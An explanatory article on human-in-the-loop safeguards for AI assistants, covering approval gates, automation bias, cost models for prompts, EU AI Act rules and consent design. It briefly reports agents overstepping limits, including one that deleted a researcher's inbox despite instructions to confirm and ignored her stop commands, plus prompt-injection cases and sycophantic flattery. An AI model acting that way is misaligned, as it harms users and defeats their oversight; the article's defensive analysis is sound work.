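# Human-in-the-loop safeguards in AI assistants: approval, informed consent, transparency and users' psychological stability

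## What human-in-the-loop safeguards are and whom they protect

A human-in-the-loop safeguard makes an AI system stop, ask, disclose information or call in a person before something happens that could harm the user or someone else. Most people who use an AI assistant have seen the simplest kind. For example, a tenant asks her assistant to answer a message from her landlord about a repair. The assistant drafts a reply, shows it to her and asks whether to send it. She glances at the draft and clicks yes, and the reply goes out under her name.

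OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early AI agent, describes the same behaviour. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. OpenAI trained this one to ask for confirmation before steps that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In the company's own tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says this figure understates the true rate because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures, and it reports 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for payments. These percentages measure how often the agent asks, not whether the tenant reads the draft before she answers, which is harder to measure.

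### In, on and over the loop

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, from an annotator who labels training data to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting them by what would happen without the person. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before the system's action takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews overall results rather than single actions.

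| Arrangement | What the assistant does | If the tenant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Drafts a reply and waits for her yes | No email leaves |
| Human on the loop | Shows the reply and sends it after a minute unless she presses stop | The email leaves |
| Human over the loop | Answers routine messages within rules she wrote beforehand; she looks through the sent folder on Fridays | Every email leaves, and she can change the rules only for later ones |

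When a product's description is vague, the right-hand column is the one to look at. An older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step below "the human has a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux object that the two differ in kind, because a human's silence blocks the action under an approval rule but allows it under a veto rule. They treat periodic review and setting rules in advance as variants of being on the loop, which they call "asynchronous" and "anticipatory", and do not use the term "over the loop".

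An agent that has only learned to request approval does not fully meet their strict definition of a gate, because if it fails to ask, the email is still sent. A gate needs software around the model that blocks the action until a person approves it.

Products can combine these arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver must confirm each lane change and can override the route, but can only adjust the emergency brake's settings beforehand, because the braking happens too fast to correct. OpenAI's agent launched with a "Watch Mode" for sensitive places such as an email or bank account, which paused the work when the user became inactive or moved to another page. This mode doesn't fit neatly into either "in the loop" or "on the loop", because the user has to be present but has nothing to decide. According to *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025),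 a person on the loop steps in on their own judgement, not in response to a request from the system. Its example is a Salesforce screen on which supervisors follow customer-service chats live and move a chat to a human colleague when they see the need.

There is some evidence on how common each arrangement is, but it comes from professional settings rather than consumer assistants. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that keep a coding agent working without step-by-step prompts. It found human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that touched a live system. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described having a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One, from the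 energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start, then gradually removed as confidence in the system grew.

The table is not a ranking from safe to unsafe. Someone who must click "approve" every time but does so without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing, and Baum and Laux think an attentive person on the loop may well protect better. They see the same distinction between presence and effective oversight in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so the test is in effect whether a person was present. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, requires that a person can oversee the system effectively.

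### Three sources of the idea

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace people's expectations of the human in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who watches an automated system and prevents unintended harm, which requires attention and enough skill to take over. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential act. Baum and Laux note that the distinction between in and on the loop bears here on whether a use of force is lawful. A defence participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out a supervisory role however good the technology becomes. In machine learning, the human has the much more modest role of supplying information, as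 in active learning, and does not protect anyone. An active learning system repeatedly selects the examples about which it is most uncertain for an annotator to label.

When the tenant says yes to an assistant, her single click counts as both a check for errors and an authorisation, and the company may also use it as data to train later models. She has little of the support that came with the older roles. A pilot has training and limits on working hours, an officer has a chain of command, and an annotator has one narrow question to answer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates particular people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. By that definition the tenant is hardly an overseer, although the assistant is designed as if she were one.

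### The user as overseer and as the person to protect

When a radiologist checks an AI system's reading of a brain scan, the check protects the patient. The user of an AI assistant is in the position of both radiologist and patient, because she has to catch the assistant's mistakes and her own money, privacy and reputation suffer if she misses one.

OpenAI's help page for its agent advises users to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", and to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious. One danger is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping the assistant will follow them. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the model on its own resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data through its visual browser. Those tests left out the automated filters and other defences that OpenAI puts around the model,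 and newer models may do better. Still, one of the listed defences is the user's glance at the draft, and few users would know what to look for.

The double role also creates a conflict of interest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an AI system should not benefit from approving its output. An employer can arrange this, but the user of a personal assistant is its overseer and wants the task done immediately. Where nobody else can check on the spot, Baum and Laux propose layered oversight, in which someone less directly involved reviews patterns across many decisions and keeps the critical distance that the frontline overseer has lost. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar structure, with real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the AI system's behaviour over time, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. An assistant's user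 can supply only the real-time layer, which leaves the rest to the company that runs the service, or to nobody. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

The user's approval does very little to protect other people. OpenAI lists user confirmations as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, but for users who ask for something harmful it lists safety training and Watch Mode instead. Confirmations would do little in those cases, since a man who wants to harass his former partner will approve the message. Protecting the recipient requires a check that doesn't depend on the sender's consent. Approval is similarly weak protection for a user who is a danger to herself, because she may approve something she would refuse a week later.

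### Transparency, informed consent and psychological stability

Human-in-the-loop safeguards have three aims. Transparency means telling users what the system is, what it is doing and how it may mislead them. Informed consent means that a person who is able to decide agrees freely, after learning and understanding what matters to the decision. Psychological stability, as a design aim and not a diagnosis, means that users can stay in touch with reality, manage their emotions and make their own decisions during long use.

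Consent depends on disclosure. If the question on the screen reads only "Send reply?" and the reply has the tenant's bank statement attached, her yes does not meaningfully cover the attachment. Disclosure is also of little use to her without a choice. Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, a person must both understand that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. A tenant who reads an accurate report of an email an hour after it was sent understands what happened but can no longer stop it.

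Disclosure and consent both presuppose a user who can judge. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A tenant who has read her landlord's message can compare it with the assistant's draft. If she has read only the assistant's summary, and the summary left out a deadline, the draft will look complete to her. She is then judging the assistant's work by the assistant's account of the facts, and Baum and Laux argue that this dependence erodes what oversight requires.

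Long conversations may also weaken judgement less visibly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges did, and users trusted and preferred them. They also cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while they rated the conversations favourably. Neither finding is about approving emails, and these studies did not test Mitchell and colleagues' plausible inference that flattered users become careless overseers. The findings do undercut the use of satisfaction as a sign that a user's judgement is intact.

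### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Stable, well-informed users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose the draft to the landlord agrees to a plumber's visit on Thursday, when the tenant will be away. If she had written the reply herself, she would have thought about her week. With a finished, fluent draft in front of her, she checks the tone and sends it, because nothing prompts her to remember that she will be away. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

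Giving people the final say does not remove this bias. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen, published in 2019, in which people formally made the decisions but algorithmic risk scores changed what they decided, in some cases making the decisions worse or less fair. The bias can also appear at the very first prompt, before a long series of prompts has worn the user down.

Automation also has slower effects, and the classic account of them is Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that increases a problem rather than reducing it. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automatic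 system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge gives several reasons why people do this badly. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may be inexperienced again when a fault occurs, and handling a fault takes more skill than usual. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process, and in manual plants they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Training cannot remove the more basic problem that the operator has to judge whether the computer decides correctly, when the plant has a computer because it decides better or faster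 than the operator.

The same largely applies to the tenant. After a year of clicking yes, she no longer remembers what she has promised to whom. The better the assistant performed during that year, the less occasion she had to stay in practice or keep up with the background. When it misreads a legal notice as a routine reminder, she lacks both the practice and the background to notice.

Bainbridge's article argues from earlier studies and industrial experience rather than an experiment, and her remedies (alarms, simulator practice, brief manual control in every shift) depend on an employer who can impose them. The half-hour limit matters most for a person on the loop, who has to stay alert while nothing happens. The remark about the log fits a person in the loop, who can come to approve requests as inattentively as operators wrote down numbers. Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim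 that overseeing agents itself erodes the abilities it requires. Bainbridge was more hopeful about people who work without time pressure, who she thought could be impressive problem solvers. The operator of a failing reactor may have only seconds to act, while an email to a landlord can usually wait until evening. An assistant that waits for approval therefore gives its user a better chance than the plant operators had, provided it asks rarely enough that she still reads what is on the screen.

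## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An assistant that seldom asks for approval must ask about the right actions. Its designers can choose most of these before launch, starting with a list of everything the system can do. They should base the list on what the tools technically permit, because product descriptions leave things out. An email connection that lets an assistant answer a tenant's landlord will often also let it forward the tenant's whole mailbox, delete old messages or create a rule that redirects new ones. A designer who lists only "answers email" will not think to require approval for those other actions.

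### Sorting the actions

Published criteria for deciding which actions need approval overlap heavily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses reversibility, effects on outside systems or other people, cost, the agent's confidence that it has understood the user, and whether the agent has done the same thing before in this context. Under its rules, irreversible actions such as deleting a file, sending an email or buying something always need approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, gives banks a similar list in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

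Designers can make some actions reversible. A mail program can hold every message for a minute so the user can cancel it, and a bin can keep deleted files for a month. Even reading a web page can do irreversible harm, because the request can carry private data in the address, and that data can't be retrieved once it is sent.

Effects on others need their own column because the user cannot accept a risk on someone else's behalf. The tenant may accept a muddled calendar for herself, but not a risk to the neighbour whose phone number is in the attachment.

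An agent's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a person should approve its next action. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, requires an agent to call for a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a set threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it has used up its permitted steps without finishing. But an agent that has misread the landlord's letter, or followed an instruction hidden in it, may be confident about its next step. ITmedia (2026), in a Japanese version of an article by the consultancy Gartner, adds other triggers that apply however confident the agent appears: legal matters, customer complaints and any attempt by the agent to act outside its permissions.

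None of these lists includes the user's vulnerability, although it changes how risky an action is. A mistaken payment of $300 might be a nuisance for one tenant but leave another unable to pay rent. A user who is 14, confused, or in the middle of a crisis is also less likely to notice that a request is wrong, so the possible loss is larger and the check is weaker. Another prompt does little for such a user. A waiting period, a spending limit set on a calmer day, or a second person the user has chosen will probably help more. When users set their own limits, the company also doesn't need to collect sensitive data to work out who is vulnerable.

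Software can then apply the sorted list in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow an action come next, and a person decides anything that neither set covers. The tenant's assistant might be forbidden to forward the whole mailbox, allowed to read and draft freely, and required to ask about everything else. It would then ask before taking an action that nobody foresaw. If the list named only the actions that need approval and allowed all others, the assistant would take that action without asking. The drawback is that the categories need maintenance. Categories that are too coarse block harmless actions, and ones that are too fine take a lot of work to keep up to date.

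### Four places for a check

A person can check an agent's work at different points. The ITmedia article distinguishes four, and the table adds the main weakness of each.

| Place of the check | What the person does | When it pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Approves or refuses a planned step | A wrong action costs more than the delay | Every request adds waiting time and labour |
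| During the task | Answers a question when the agent is unsure | Redirecting the agent now is cheaper than redoing the work | The agent has to recognise that it is unsure |
| Before release | Reviews finished work that the system is holding back | The agent can work at full speed until the last step | The work may already have had effects elsewhere |
| Afterwards, by sampling | Examines a share of completed cases | The aim is to find drift and repeated errors | The harm in those cases has already happened |

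For a single email, checking before the action is the same as checking before release, but in longer tasks the two differ. Suppose the tenant asks her assistant to find a new flat, and it writes to ten letting agencies before presenting a shortlist. If she reviews only the shortlist, the ten agencies will already know that she wants to move.

Questions during the task are mostly requests for information, and the agent can sometimes find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking mathematically. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has only about a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer.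 At some point, asking becomes better than searching again. In the model, an agent with other work to do can also be better off asking early, since it can carry on while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, so their results concern when to ask, not whether people catch errors.

Reviewing a random sample of actions can catch a repeated error but will probably miss a single disastrous one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes an invented purchasing agent that is allowed to reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor hides an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A reviewer who checks a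 random 5% of orders has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular bad order, but about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the forty. More frequent reviews also help, since a weekly review could have stopped this agent after about ten orders.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Sorting gives a rough order of priority, and a simple calculation shows where to draw the line. Let p be the chance that an action of a given kind is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, c the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops) and k the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss per action is p × L. With a prompt, the reviewer stops a share c of the harm and the rest gets through, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − c) + k. The second amount is smaller than the first when

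p × L × c > k

The penalty k for asking a person includes more than the click. Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task as separate penalties. For an approval prompt, k should also account for harmless actions the reviewer wrongly refuses.

In an invented example, a type of payment has a p of 0.1%, an L of $10,000 and a k of $1, which is two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. The expected loss per payment is $10. The prompt saves $10 × c, so it pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of harmful payments. At a catch rate of 50% it saves $5 for each dollar spent, and at 5% it saves 50 cents. To know whether the prompt is worthwhile, a designer has to measure the catch rate in tests with planted errors. The result depends just as much on the estimate of p. If the true figure is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 and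 the prompt would only break even with a perfect reviewer.

By the same arithmetic, asking only when there is a warning sign can be better than asking every time. Among 1,000 such payments, one on average is harmful. Asking about all of them costs $1,000 and, at a catch rate of 30%, prevents $3,000 of expected loss, for a net gain of $2,000. Suppose that 100 of the payments go to new recipients and that these include the harmful one 80% of the time. Asking only about those costs $100 and prevents $2,400 of expected loss, for a net gain of $2,300. The user answers a tenth as many prompts and is better off, even if she reads each one no more carefully.

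The case for review is stronger when errors spread. Darapaneni and colleagues model the expected cost per action as T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of one review, h the harm per unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds r and nothing when it does not. If β is positive and h is below r, it can be best to review only some actions, leaving a share a = (r − h)/(2βh) unreviewed. With β at 1.5, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when h is 0.3 times r, but only 8% when h is 0.8 times r. The formula assumes that a review catches every error, so it overstates what real reviewers achieve. Darapaneni and colleagues also stress that nobody has measured these quantities for working agents.

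Both calculations treat prompts as independent, so they omit approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. A user might answer twenty prompts a day, each guarding against an expected loss of $10, and catch half of the harmful actions. Taken alone, a twenty-first prompt guarding against an expected loss of $4 is worth adding, since it saves about $2 and costs $1. But if it also reduces her catch rate from 50% to 49%, she loses $2 across the other twenty prompts and ends up about $1 worse off. A prompt is therefore worth adding only if it saves more than its own cost plus the losses it causes by reducing attention to the other prompts.

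Some decisions belong to the user regardless of how the calculation comes out. An assistant may be able to predict with near certainty that the tenant will renew her lease, accept a job or end a friendship, and the message may be easy to correct, but she should still decide. The law treats some decisions similarly. Darapaneni and colleagues include this in their model as a constraint that allows no unreviewed actions, regardless of cost, for certain decisions with legal effect on a person. The calculation also handles losses to third parties poorly. A designer can include them in L, but the user who answers the prompt does not bear them and may not look for them.

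### Fewer questions through sandboxes and narrow permissions

Designers can also reduce the number of actions that need approval by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. A coding agent in a sandbox can freely edit and delete files and run code on a copy of a project, and the developer decides once, just before the changes reach the live system, whether to accept them. This may replace fifty small approvals with one larger one, which takes longer to review properly. It also depends on the sandbox having no way out that its designers overlooked.

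Narrow permissions limit the loss from a mistake. If the tenant's assistant pays from a prepaid card with $100 on it, a wrong payment can cost her at most $100. If the probability p of a wrong payment is 0.1%, the expected loss is at most 10 cents, so a prompt that costs $1 would cost more than it saves even if the reviewer caught every error. She might also let the assistant write freely to people she has written to before and require approval only for new addresses.

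A limit on each action does not limit the total. The purchasing agent kept every order within its 50,000-rupee limit, but forty orders could have added up to 2 million rupees. A monthly ceiling would have ended the episode earlier. It also matters where the software enforces a limit. Darapaneni and colleagues put the check at the tool call, when the agent tries to use a payment service or send a message, and the possible results are allow, review or deny. The check runs outside the model, so a hidden instruction that misleads the model does not remove the limit. They add that an agent that passes work to another agent should never pass on more authority than it has. They also calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, five handovers lose about 14%.

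### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act partly determines which actions need a person's approval in high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is among the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among these uses.

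Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the provider must match the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

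The provider must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since someone can know about the bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing the bias. Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2), which the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises as assigning people with competence, training and authority.

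These rules don't generally require a person to approve each action. A stop button and the power to reverse a result work just as well for a person on the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes when needed. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

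The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

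Most general assistants are not high-risk systems, so Article 14 will not require their makers to add approval steps, even after those dates. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include telling users that they are dealing with AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, but they do not require an assistant to get approval before sending an email. The company therefore decides whether the tenant's assistant asks first. A company can still use Article 14 as a checklist, though it is designed for trained overseers rather than private users.

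Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. Read literally, this could cover many assistants marketed for every purpose. An employer that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool may itself take on the provider's duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the draft, human involvement does not affect the classification, so adding an approval button would not make a high-risk system exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

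### Signs that the checks are in the wrong place

A growing queue is the easiest sign to see. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, so if agents send 300 a day, the backlog grows by 60 daily. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, developer documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code that sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. When a request expires, its examples escalate or reject it. If a system approved expired requests instead, actions would go ahead unless someone rejected them in time, usually without anyone having decided that they should.

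Approval queues also add to running costs. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand, and Pan, an executive at a software vendor, has an interest in more automation. A high share is a reason to find out what the checks catch, though it does not prove that they are misplaced.

When one person supervises several agents, the order of the questions can cause part of the delay. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. They prove that scoring each agent separately cannot always give the best order, because the right choice depends on what else is waiting. In their simulations, a policy that estimated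 how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average penalty 18 to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

When users choose "always allow" or switch to a setting without prompts, it is a sign that they find the prompts too burdensome. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes five permission levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranging from asking about everything dangerous to having no approval gates. If many users move to the last level, the designers should look at which prompts came just before the switch. Often these will be about small, reversible actions and can be removed, so that a user who is tired of confirming calendar entries doesn't also stop confirming payments.

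A checkpoint where the reviewer never refuses anything is harder to interpret, because the agent may be reliable or nobody may be reading the requests. Pan accepts that a bank may keep such a checkpoint for audit or accountability, but expects the bank to be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

Approval records don't show harm from actions that nobody thought to make subject to approval. All forty orders were within the purchasing agent's authority, so no request ever reached a person. Designers have to look for such cases in complaints, bank statements and samples of completed work. They also need to repeat the original inventory whenever the agent gets a new tool, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an assistant cannot leak the tenant's files just by reading them, but it can if it is also able to open web pages.

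## Writing a request for consent that users can act on

A well-timed request for consent can still fail if the user cannot tell what she is agreeing to. Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than software has, and its doctrine of informed consent gives designers a set of conditions to check their requests against.

### The conditions of informed consent

In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two senses of the term. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to carry out a proposal that she substantially understands, without being controlled by others. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can sign a valid form without understanding it, and a 16-year-old can decide responsibly without being legally able to consent. A click on "Allow" gives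 a company the institutional kind of consent. Whether the user has also given autonomous authorisation depends largely on the information in the prompt.

Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American doctors what informed consent meant. Only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient. Designers make the same mistake when they treat a displayed notice as consent. The table restates five elements of Beauchamp and Faden's analysis as requirements for a consent prompt.

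| Condition | In medicine | Requirement on a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient is able to understand and decide | Important requests wait until the user can think about them, and go to someone else if she cannot decide |
| Disclosure | The doctor gives the facts a reasonable patient needs in order to choose | The prompt states what will change, who is affected and whether the user can undo it |
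| Understanding | The patient grasps those facts | The prompt describes consequences in everyday words and leaves out the names of tools |
| Voluntariness | Nobody controls the decision | Refusing is as easy as agreeing and costs the user nothing unrelated |
| Authorisation | The patient knowingly permits a particular intervention | A yes covers one stated action, and the software carries out only that action |

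The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent given her values. The reasonable-patient standard suits the default text of a prompt, while the individual standard is a reason to let users choose additional things to be asked about. For example, a tenant hiding her new address from a former partner will want a warning about every message that contains it, though most people would find such warnings tiresome.

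A consent form that discloses every serious risk may be too long to understand. Another problem is that people have already seen so many prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few users read or understood the permission screens shown during app installation, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. A request therefore has to start with the few facts that could change the user's answer, with the rest one click away.

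### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose a letting agency has asked the tenant for photos of a leak, and her assistant decides to share the folder where she keeps them. A bad prompt might read:

> The assistant wants to update sharing permissions. Continue?
>
> Buttons: Allow. Always allow.

A better one would be:

> Give Hillside Lettings access to your folder "Flat"? Only you can open this folder now. It holds 14 files, including three bank statements. If you share it, Hillside Lettings will be able to read and download all 14. I'm asking because the agency's email of 3 March requests photos of the leak. You can end the access at any time, but you cannot get back copies the agency has already made. [Share the folder] [Don't share] [Send only the two photos]

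The second prompt names the target, its current state, the exact change, the reason and whether the user can undo the action. By comparing the reason with the change, she can see that the agency wants two photos but would get her bank statements. The third button follows Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that a gate can offer several alternatives. Most prompts offer a single proposal to accept or reject.

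The present state is the easiest part for designers to leave out, because it isn't part of the action. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, agents create a new difficulty because the information a person needs to judge an action may be outside the action itself. For example, "Share folder" is the same command whether the folder holds holiday pictures or bank statements.

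Software can fill in the target, the current state and the change from the user's account and the pending command. Only the reason has to come from the model, and it should cite something the user can open and check. A request can also omit information the software already has. In Cloudflare's sample code for approving expenses, the program has the amount, a description and the requester's name, but the message it generates for the approver mentions only the amount.

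*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared about whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Working out what happened requires a record as well as a prompt. The record should include the text the user saw, since an entry such as "approved at 14:02" shows little about what she approved.

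### Enforcement, scope and withdrawal

A well-written consent request protects users only if the agent can't act without showing it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletions.

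Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to enforce users' rules. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model labels what the tool can do, such as spending money or deleting files. When the agent tries to use the tool, the proxy looks up the user's rule for that label and forwards the command, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules apply, it applies the strictest. If no rule applies or the label is uncertain, it asks the user. On 100 previously unseen tools, deliberately chosen to be difficult, the labels matched human judgement of the tool's main action 90% of the time. A wrong label assigned with high confidence still triggers the wrong rule, so it would be safer for designers to label the most dangerous tools by hand.

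Commercial products vary in what they let users control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tried in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode controls a remote browser, for which they could not set any permissions.

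Each approval must also apply to one exact action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* mentions research on "approval laundering", in which the system executes a different action from the one the user approved. Software can prevent the simplest form of this by storing the folder, recipient and level of access that the user saw, and executing the action only with those details. If the agent changes any of them, it must ask again.

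Consent covers only certain actions, and agents tend to go beyond them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only those on her own machine. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer made similar mistakes, such as treating an earlier approval as permission for a similar action. The tenant's assistant would make the same mistake if it treated her permission to send two photos as permission to send whatever the agency asks for next.

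Facts can change while a request waits, so consent needs to expire. Cloudflare's approval gates can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, and by then, for example, the tenant a request concerns may have moved out. A one-off approval should expire within hours or days, and a standing approval should expire when the task ends or on a date the user can see. If the user approves a request too late, the assistant should show a new one with the current facts.

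Refusing should take the same number of clicks as agreeing, and the two buttons should be the same size. The bad prompt above has no refusal button, so the user would have to close the window and guess what that does. After a refusal, the agent should not reword the request and ask again, because a user who says no four times and then yes has probably agreed because she is tired of being asked.

To withdraw consent, users need a page that lists every standing permission with a switch beside it, and the switch has to affect tasks already under way. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their permissions later, but that the research proposals largely overlook this. Once an action is complete, withdrawing consent can only limit further harm, so the prompt has to say beforehand what the user cannot undo.

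### Consent to memory and training

Assistants also ask for consent to use data, either for memory, where the assistant keeps notes from one conversation for later ones, or for training, where the company uses conversations to build later models. Both requests are hard to judge because the consequences come much later and in a different setting. With memory, for example, the tenant might mention her rent arrears while drafting a letter in March, and the assistant might bring them up in June while she is showing her sister a recipe.

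A switch labelled "Improve your experience" fails the disclosure condition because it doesn't specify how the data will be used. A request that meets the condition would ask separately whether the assistant may remember the arrears, whether it may use them in unrelated conversations, whether the company may train models on the conversation, and whether its staff may read it. A person could reasonably agree to the first and refuse the rest.

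Users cannot easily give specific consent to training, because nobody can list every future use of their data. Research on human tissue faces the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists usually object to blanket consent. It also notes that, since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood in one trial agree to its use in later trials without being asked each time. By analogy, a company can ask for broad consent to training if it says plainly that the consent is broad.

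Settings that are on by default rely on presumed consent. Critics quoted in the Stanford entry call this a fiction, because silence expresses consent only where there is a convention that it does. Defenders make the weaker claim that most people would agree if asked. A company can test this claim by asking a random sample of users in neutral terms. If most decline, the company has no basis for presuming that the others agree.

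The Stanford entry also discusses patients whose doctor invites them to join a study the doctor is running. They may fear that refusing will affect their care, even though the doctor has made no threat, and many consider such consent involuntary. Users may similarly suspect that an assistant will serve them worse if they refuse to let their data be used for training. The request should say that it won't, and this has to be true. Refusing memory does have a disadvantage, because the assistant will not know the user's history, and the prompt can say so without exaggerating.

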